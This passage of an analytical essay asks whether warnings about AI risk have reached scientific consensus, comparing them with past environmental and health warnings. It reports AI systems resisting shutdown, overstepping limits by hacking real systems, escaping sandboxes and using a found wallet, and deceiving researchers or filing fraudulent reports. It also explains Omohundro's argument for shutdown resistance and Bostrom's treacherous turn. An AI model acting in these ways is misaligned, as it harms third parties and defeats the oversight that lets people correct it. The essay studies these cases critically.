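The rule does not show how much longer than 38 years the slowest warnings might take, so at year 60 belief in the warning could be anywhere from zero to 4.8%. At year 18 it would be between 9 and 13%. For warming in 1991, with three past lags and four gaps, the upper limit would have been about 6%. That is low for a warning that was right, but new evidence could still have raised belief in it.

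Disputed dates make the figures even less certain. If we count up to the first official findings, the lags are 7, 13, 14 and 38 years, and belief at year 18 falls from 11% to 6%. If we start the count from Adler for smoking, Dahl for acid rain, Arrhenius for greenhouse warming, and Molina and Rowland for ozone, belief is 16% at year 18 and still 6% at year 60.

*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) extends Hill's rule to observations known only to lie within a range, such as 7 to 14 years for smoking. It can also include cases still waiting for consensus. But the method assumes that the timing of inspections is unrelated to the timing of the events, and official panels do not meet at random. NASA and its partners, for example, set up the Ozone Trends Panel because ozone seemed to be disappearing.

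### The warnings that are missing

Hill's rule also assumes that the next warning is comparable to the earlier ones. The four cases are a biased sample because all of them proved right and all have reached consensus. They cannot include a true warning that has gone 50 years without consensus and will take another 20 to reach it. If there were two such warnings, four of the six true cases would still lack consensus at year 18, and belief would be 14% instead of 11%. Leaving out slow cases makes true warnings look quicker to reach consensus than they are, so a long wait seems to count against a warning more than it should.

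Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a treatment cures some patients and others will eventually relapse. They use *cure models*, which treat the patients who have not relapsed so far as a mix of those who are cured and those who will relapse later. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) that such a model can estimate the cured share only if the study lasts longer than the slowest relapse takes. If the study ends too early, statisticians cannot tell the cured patients from those who have yet to relapse.

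Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give the example of a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The last relapse or death came more than a year before the end, so the curve showing the share of patients still alive without a relapse had levelled off. When they used only the first year of the same data, the curve was still falling, and they could not tell from it where it would level off.

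The equivalent study of warnings would list every warning made in some period, true or not, and follow them until the slowest true one was accepted. One warning is known to have taken 38 years to be accepted, so the study would need to run for at least four decades, and nobody knows how much longer.

### When should the clock start?

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked for it and could have found it. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a bear that may have visited a cabin. If someone searches the snow and finds no tracks, a visit is less likely. But the lack of tracks isn't evidence against a visit if nobody went outside to look, or if a friend at the cabin always covers them up.

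By this standard, much of the waiting in the four histories gave little evidence about whether the warnings were true. Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs, but in 1975 no panel could have found that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer, because nobody had yet reported a loss. The lack of a finding was about equally likely whether the warning was true or false, so it should not have changed anyone's belief. Measured from 1985, when Farman's team published the Antarctic losses, the wait was only three years. In 1990 the IPCC thought clear detection of human-caused warming was still years away, so the absence of an earlier finding was weak evidence against such warming.

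It is fairer to count the wait from when the decisive observation becomes possible, but people who believe in a warning can abuse this by always saying that the test is still years away. They can guard against that suspicion by stating in advance what observation would settle the question and why it can't be made yet. The Charney panel did part of this in 1979, when it explained that the oceans might delay noticeable warming for decades.

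Geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as significant even where they had little hope of finding any. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions a hypothesis depends on. A long wait for consensus could likewise lead people to ask which test is missing and why nobody has done it.

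### The search for false alarms

The calculation also needs a starting probability that a warning is true, and estimating it requires counting false alarms as well as true warnings.

Governments had wrongly regarded all 14 hazards in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection as harmless. The editors also wanted to include the opposite mistake, in which a government had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. They invited industry representatives to suggest examples but found none suitable to print. Some people recommended *Facts Versus Fears*, an American publication with about 25 supposed cases. The editors offered to print the strongest half-dozen, but by their account the people who had recommended it did not think the cases were robust enough. Other suggestions included the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug", the fear that computers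 would fail in 2000.

The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and opened its 2013 volume with a chapter on it, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation. They classed a case as a *regulatory false positive* if authorities had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They consulted international reviews first, then national ones, and turned to journal articles if there was no official review.

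| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The list of alleged mistakes included acid rain, ozone loss, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Books published in 1994 and 1995 had presented the first three as exaggerated or unfounded. People can therefore confidently but wrongly dismiss a warning as a false alarm long after an official panel has accepted it.

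Hansen and Tickner's count of four false positives in 88 warnings omits at least one false alarm, the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which they excluded because no government had restricted the vaccine. If only the 28 real risks and the four false positives count, 88% of the warnings were true. If the 11 unregulated alarms were all false, which is doubtful, the share falls to 65%. If the 32 undecided cases were false as well, it falls to 37%.

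A risk labeled "real" may also have been exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner gave acid rain that label because an American assessment in 1996 found damage to some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude. The same assessment found no known harm to most forests. The label is right about acid rain in general, but the table omits that some scientists had predicted forests would die across Europe.

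The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt but objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real. In some cases the team had treated an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. Such standards could classify a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

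The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the 2013 chapter in an article on the Cambridge Network website. It pointed out that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's own judgement, and disputed their classing of genetically modified crops as undecided. Hansen and Tickner had conceded that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try. They also suggested that governments are so reluctant to regulate that they seldom get the chance to make this kind of mistake. If so, the low count may reflect that reluctance and doesn't show how often warnings are true.

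Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that uses a less lopsided sample. Mazur took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher's list, so he had not picked them for how they turned out. With decades of later evidence available, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. The starting figure matters more here than the wait. A warning that starts with an 18 in 31 (58%) chance of being valid would still have a 41% chance after 18 years without consensus, compared with 11% for one that starts at 20%.

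Mazur also found that warnings were more often true if the news came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of press coverage made no difference. But the list included only warnings that had become controversial, so his 58% does not apply to every claim of danger in a scientific journal.

### False alarms come to an end too

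The calculation so far is based on the assumption that false alarms stay unresolved forever, but researchers disprove some of them quickly. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, and two popular theories about influenza cycles suggested that a major epidemic was due. Within two months, the experts President Gerald Ford consulted had voted unanimously for mass vaccination. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and by the end of the following winter the warning had been disproved.

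Other false alarms took longer to resolve. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animal studies suggested harm. The World Health Organization declared in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. The study that linked the MMR vaccine to autism appeared in 1998. Official reviews began to reject the link in 1999, and ten of the study's 13 authors withdrew their support for it in 2004.

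If researchers disprove false alarms as quickly as true warnings win consensus, a long wait doesn't change how likely a warning is to be true. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true, and by year 18 half of the true ones have won consensus and researchers have disproved half of the false ones. That leaves 10 true and 40 false warnings, so the chance that a remaining warning is true is still 20%. If researchers have disproved three-quarters of the false alarms, only 20 of these remain, and the chance rises to 33%. A warning that has survived serious attempts to refute it can therefore become more credible over time. But 32 of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases were still undecided, so many false alarms may last a long time. Nobody has measured whether true warnings or false alarms last longer.

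The swine flu vote also shows that experts can unite quickly behind a false alarm. The panel was voting on a vaccination programme, not formally finding that an epidemic would come, so its vote was not an assessed consensus. But if panels sometimes endorse false alarms, the lack of an endorsement is weaker evidence against a warning.

A long wait can therefore justify a moderate loss of confidence if people have been looking for the harm with methods that could find it. But the length of the wait cannot refute or confirm a warning, and direct evidence can easily outweigh it. In the original example, 18 years of waiting reduced the odds that the warning was true from 1:4 to 1:8. A measurement ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false would raise them to 10:8, a probability of 56%. The flights over Antarctica had this kind of effect.

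## When did warnings about AI begin, and who has assessed them?

Before comparing AI with the four earlier cases, we need to separate several claims that often go under the single name "AI risk".

- *Misbehaviour*: AI systems sometimes deceive people or go beyond their instructions.
- *Persistence*: They will continue to do so as they grow more capable, despite developers' efforts to stop it.
- *Loss of control*: People could lose control of such systems and be unable to regain it.
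- *Extinction*: A loss of control could end in the death of everyone.

Each claim goes further than the one before, so a person or an official panel can accept the first and reject the rest. All four concern what AI systems might do against people's wishes. They leave out harm that people might deliberately cause with AI, such as cyberattacks.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) names three founders of computing who worried early about losing control of machines: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good.

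Turing argued in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He had no thinking machine to study, and the lecture was published only after his death.

Wiener, an American mathematician, described a more specific danger in the journal *Science* in 1960. A machine pursues the purpose people give it, which may differ from what they really want. If it also works too fast for them to step in, they may notice the mistake too late. His evidence that machines could surpass their makers was a draughts program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, which improved with practice until it could beat Samuel.

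Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what follows from its program. But the danger Wiener described came from a machine carrying out a badly chosen purpose exactly, which requires no will.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason why people might lose control of machines quickly. A machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

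Under the common rule, all three are precursors. They had arguments but almost no evidence, and no continuous research on controlling such machines followed.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would also try to stay switched on, acquire resources, improve itself and prevent anyone from changing its goal, because these things help with nearly every goal. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist being switched off.

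The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the robot always chooses the action that gives it the most wins on average. It expects *N* more wins if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Resisting has a probability *q* of success and uses up time in which the robot could have won *c* games. Resisting is then the better choice whenever

*q* × *N* > *c*.

If the robot would win 1,000 more games by staying on, even a 1% chance of preventing a shutdown is worth ten wins on average. It will therefore resist if that means giving up only five. It resists because it can't win games while it is off, not because it fears death or was told to survive. Researchers now call the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying on, *instrumental convergence*.

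Omohundro took his idea of a rational agent from economics and had no experiments to support it. His argument applies best to a system that plans far ahead to maximise a single score, and in 2008 nobody had built one that could do so outside narrow tasks such as games. Designers might also avoid the problem, for instance by making the robot value a shutdown as highly as continued play. Omohundro allowed for this by saying that the drives would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. His argument therefore identifies a problem for designers to solve but doesn't show that they will fail.

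### Bostrom's superintelligence

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to human extinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a machine far cleverer than any human could have a goal as trivial as making paperclips. If it were powerful enough, such a machine would have reasons to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and they use land, energy and materials that it could turn into paperclips.

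Bostrom also explained why tests might fail to reveal the danger. A weak system with a harmful goal does best by behaving well, because people can still stop it. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it no longer has any reason to cooperate. He called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

This part of the argument is hard to test, because we would expect good behaviour both from a safe system and from a dangerous one waiting for a chance to act. Finding no bad behaviour therefore shows very little. Bostrom relied on reasoning and analogies, and he warned that many of his points were probably wrong.

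### The problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) began with the machine-learning methods that engineers were already using. Dario Amodei, then at Google and now head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote it with five colleagues. They asked how an ordinary system might do harm its designers had not intended, and set aside extreme scenarios.

Many of their examples involved a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid them. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Its owners could not inspect every job, so it might learn to do well only on the ones they checked. While learning, it might try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Cleaning methods that were safe in an office might be unsafe in a factory.

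The robot was imaginary, but Amodei and his colleagues proposed experiments on each of the five problems, which made their warning much easier to test than Bostrom's. Researchers have worked on the problems since. In one later experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a program learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the program went to the old spot instead.

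### How long have these warnings waited?

| Work | Claim | Status under the common rule | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Loss of control | Precursor | 75 |
| Wiener, 1960 | Misbehaviour | Precursor | 66 |
| Good, 1965 | Loss of control | Precursor | 61 |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Persistence and loss of control | First credible warning | 18 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extinction | First credible warning | 12 |
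| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Misbehaviour | First credible warning | 10 |

Omohundro's paper has two entries because a system that protects its own goal would resist correction as well as shutdown. For both entries, the count could start earlier, because a few people, notably the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been working on the problem since the early 2000s. It could also start later, because very few researchers took up the subject before Bostrom's book.

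A sceptic could object that Omohundro never worked out a mechanism as Molina and Rowland did for CFCs. Molina and Rowland could use measured reaction speeds and known quantities of gas, while Omohundro had only a theory of how an ideal agent would behave. If that disqualifies him, the first credible warning about loss of control came in 2014 at the earliest.

The count of 75 years since Turing starts from a precursor, so it is comparable only with the other counts that start from one, which ranged from 45 years for smoking to 99 for greenhouse warming.

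The first official finding came 7 to 14 years after the warnings about smoking, acid rain and ozone, and 38 years after the warning about greenhouse warming. It has been 18 years since Omohundro's paper, longer than the lag for any of the first three but less than half the lag for warming. It has been ten years since *Concrete Problems*, which is longer than the lag for smoking but not for the others.

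But the earlier warnings were about things that already existed. People were smoking cigarettes in 1950, and factories were making CFCs in 1974. Omohundro warned about machines that nobody had built, so for much of the 18 years researchers had nothing suitable to examine. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to this kind of AI, appeared only in late 2022.

### The International AI Safety Report

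Governments commissioned the first international assessment at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They wanted a shared scientific account of the capabilities and risks of *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between, and the later one, the *Second key update* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The reports do not recommend policies.

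The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed to it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States. AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, commented on drafts. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

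The 2025 edition described loss of control as "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It reported that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", with some experts considering it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. For it to happen, AI systems would need abilities well beyond those they had at the time, and researchers had seen only "modest advancement" towards such abilities since May 2024.

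In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still called loss-of-control scenarios hypothesised. They now saw the first signs of the abilities involved, but judged these still too weak to make such a scenario possible. They wrote that loss of control would require three conditions. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about all three.

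On misbehaviour, the 2026 edition accepts that existing systems sometimes act against the intentions of developers and users, and that researchers have got them to deceive in simple ways in laboratory tests. On persistence, it found "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a danger of losing control, though it reported early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how their developers reward them.

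On extinction, they reported only that some experts "give credence" to it and others find such catastrophes implausible. They took no position on who is right.

The assessment covered evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. They have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control may be out of date as of December 2026.

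### The United Nations panel

A UN General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Supporters hoped it would do for AI what the IPCC does for climate, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree about AI without telling governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military uses.

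The panel has 40 members from every region of the world. They serve three-year terms and represent no government or company, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* explains. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel still has two American members, the same number as China.

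The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. It uses firmer wording on misbehaviour than the *International AI Safety Report*. The members describe AI models as "capable of active deception" and say that people increasingly observe it in practice. They see no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and write that "evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them".

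The panel concluded that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and stated that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It also considered Good's idea of machines that build better machines. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and the panel noted that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder.

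The panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report's executive summary does not mention human extinction. Ressa came closer in a statement that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, saying that the risks "to our species" were too high. Bengio said in the same announcement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. His claim is weak because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 90%.

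The members recorded their own disagreements only in general terms. The report represents "a broad consensus", but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They described wide differences among economists, whose forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary about tenfold. They described no comparable differences over loss of control, did not estimate its likelihood and did not include it in their examples of questions they could not yet answer confidently. Readers therefore can't tell whether the members agreed about loss of control or left their differences out.

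The panel expects to publish briefs on particular topics before its first comprehensive report in 2027. That report should be ready for a meeting of governments in New York in May, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*.

### Could either body declare a consensus?

Both count as assessment bodies, but collecting evidence is different from agreeing on what it shows. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) praised the *International AI Safety Report* as the best available summary of the evidence but argued that no institution was working to form a scientific consensus on AI policy.

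Bommasani contrasted this with the IPCC, whose authors meet repeatedly, try to settle their differences by argument, and express any remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Neither AI body has done this for loss of control.

Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the job. It attracts more than 16,000 people and has a strong reputation among scientists, but it depends heavily on funding from AI companies. He wrote before the UN panel existed, and the panel may come to do that job instead. Its preliminary report appeared less than five months after the vote on its members, but speed alone is no reason to dismiss it, since Charney's group met for only five days.

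The two AI assessments are not independent. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel also cites that report for some of its statements about AI behaving in ways people did not intend. The panel's agreement with the report therefore adds less support than an independent review would.

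Bengio has also argued publicly that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, so a critic could say he is judging his own warning. The same objection applied to the 1981 committee on acid rain, though the committee turned out to be right. The surest way to meet the objection would be to appoint a panel like the Surgeon General's committee of 1964, with no members who had taken a public position on the question.

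Other official statements are narrower. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board warned that AI deception "can result in the loss of control of AI systems", according to the United Nations University. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research, which doesn't imply agreement that the risk is real.

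Surveys and open letters show what individual experts think. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a survey of thousands of researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In Field's own survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate them. Only about one in ten of those he contacted replied, so his percentages may not represent experts as a whole.

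### How far has each claim come?

Of the warnings about AI, the one about misbehaviour is closest to consensus. Both bodies accept that AI systems already deceive people or break instructions, which is close to agreement on attribution. If the 2026 findings count as agreement, the lag between warning and agreement was ten years. The closest parallel is the OECD's 1977 finding that sulphur crosses borders, which settled only one step of Odén's argument.

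The main objection is that much of the evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models then disabled a simulated monitoring system. A sceptic could say the models were following their instructions rather than exceeding them. The OECD, by contrast, had measured real pollution in 11 countries.

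The debate about persistence is more like the one about warming before 1979, when physicists agreed on the basic effect but not on how strong it would be. AI researchers agree that current systems misbehave but do not know whether greater ability will make this worse or better training will remove it. Early signs from reward hacking suggest that greater ability will make it worse, but the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* did not find them strong enough to draw a conclusion.

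There is no agreement on the mechanism for loss of control of AI. The panels of 1976 and 1979 accepted that CFCs *would* destroy ozone and that carbon dioxide *would* warm the planet. The AI bodies have found only that people *could* lose control if several conditions were met, and they have not estimated how likely that is. The UN panel went a little further by stating that the risk is growing, though it may still be small.

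On extinction, neither body has gone beyond reporting that some experts take the risk seriously. The claim that AI could cause human extinction is still at the stage of a first credible warning, and those who doubt Bostrom's mechanism would not yet call it credible.

Scientists could also never agree to attribute human extinction to AI, because nobody would be left to make the finding. They could attribute a permanent loss of control to AI only after it was too late to prevent it. For both claims, agreement on mechanism is therefore the last milestone that could still be useful. That agreement took two years for ozone and 22 for warming. As of December 2026, 18 years have passed since Omohundro's paper and 12 since Bostrom's book.

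## Has anything been observed in AI systems that could settle the dispute?

The measurements that persuaded expert panels about smoking, ozone and warming agreed with the warning and, in each case, contradicted the prediction of a leading rival explanation. For example, if wind had moved the ozone away from Antarctica, gases from the lower atmosphere should have increased there, and they did not. Researchers also measured the size of the effect, and other people could check it. An American cohort study of smokers found much the same pattern as the British one, and Fisher could recalculate Doll and Hill's results on inhaling because he had their original counts.

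The dispute about AI is over whether systems that misbehave now will continue to do so as they become more capable, and whether people could lose control of them. The misbehaviour seen so far may be ordinary faults that engineers will reduce, or researchers may have provoked it by putting AI models in contrived situations. To settle the dispute, an observation would have to turn out one way if the warning is right and another way if either of these rival explanations is.

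### Sabotaging a shutdown

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would resist being shut down. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested this on OpenAI's o3 model. They explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, but it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

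The measured effect is in the direction Omohundro expected, but the seven sabotaged runs don't show that his explanation is right, because another fits them equally well. He thought a system would resist being turned off because it could work out that it would achieve nothing once it was off. Training might instead have given o3 a habit of removing obstacles to finishing a task, with no planning involved.

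### An attack on a real software maintainer

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced stronger evidence by accident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having the model try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

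In the most serious case, an AI system submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The simplest innocent explanation is that the model mistook real people for part of the simulation. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a full simulation and reran it. They read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and also asked it directly which actions were within the scope of the exercise. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

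If honest confusion explained all the attacks, they should have stopped in those situations. The result counts against one rival explanation, which few other findings about AI behaviour do. It doesn't completely rule out confusion, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influenced it during a long task. The targets in the rebuilt exercise were also simulated, so the model reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make models harder to monitor. They found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is not specific to how Anthropic trained one model.

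### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page of misbehaviour by its models. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

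In one case, an agent doing research got around a block on a government website after its first request was refused, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, it questioned several times whether this was ethical before going ahead. In another case, on 26 June, an agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen them. OpenAI found out in September.

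In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The government did not hear of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

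These cases show that agents can break rules to finish a task even when they aren't taking part in a hacking exercise. They don't show how often this happens, because calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The cluster of cases in May and June might mean that the agents' behavior got worse or that OpenAI examined those months more closely. Better diagnosis was once a similar possible explanation for the rise in recorded lung cancer.

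Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The fourth was among transcripts that this search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

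Such intrusions were therefore very rare in Anthropic's records, if the search worked. Anthropic had used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million transcripts, and AI reviewers aren't always reliable. In OpenAI's case of 6 October, a model that was supposed to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Who could check these reports?

Outsiders have verified only a little of this record. The clearest example of outside verification is an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit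 history, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after they published.

Most of the evidence is in the companies' own files. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has been able to examine some of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning about dangerous behaviour using only the company's report. Anthropic could also veto their review, though it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions. Under those terms, reviewers can find flaws in the company's argument but can't discover incidents the report leaves out. They expect better access in future.

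Two important results from the autumn depend almost entirely on the companies' word. In September OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company confirmed to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. The model had reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

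In November Anthropic reported an improvement in tests using a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed computer environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside it. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

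### Early signs, ordinary faults or products of the tests?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the most alarmed view. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, he says models that get round their restrictions to complete a task show early forms of instrumental convergence, the tendency Omohundro described, and calls this "the most classic alignment failure of all". The hospital and wallet cases fit his description well, because each agent met an obstacle, acquired a resource or access it had not been given, and carried on.

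But in both cases the agent was trying to do what someone had asked. Neither report describes an agent trying to gain lasting power or to prevent people from correcting it later, which are the aims that would lead to a loss of control. An agent that takes whatever it needs for its current task may be an early sign of the problem Omohundro foresaw, or it may just be careless about permission.

Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on the Hugging Face hack, has suggested a more ordinary cause. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work, and a model that cheats undetected still earns the reward, so it becomes more likely to cheat next time. In the hospital case, OpenAI's grader had marked as correct some answers that involved breaking in. Engineers can work on a cause like this, and OpenAI says it has improved the grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing,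 and extended its monitoring.

Bengio is one of the best-known people to warn of catastrophe from AI, but someone who thinks the faults are ordinary could also accept this explanation of his. The disagreement is about whether graders can keep up as models learn to hide their mistakes better. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that training can remove at least some bad behaviour quickly, but OpenAI's grader of 6 October had itself misbehaved. OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

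A sceptic may suspect that the tests produced the behaviour, and this explains much of the hacking evidence. AISI had asked for hacking, connected the model to the internet and turned off its safeguards. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because someone had set the system up wrongly. Attacks on computers are unsurprising in hacking exercises. This explanation works less well for the hospital data, because the agent was looking for public statistics and nothing in Forlini's account suggests that anyone had designed the task to tempt it.

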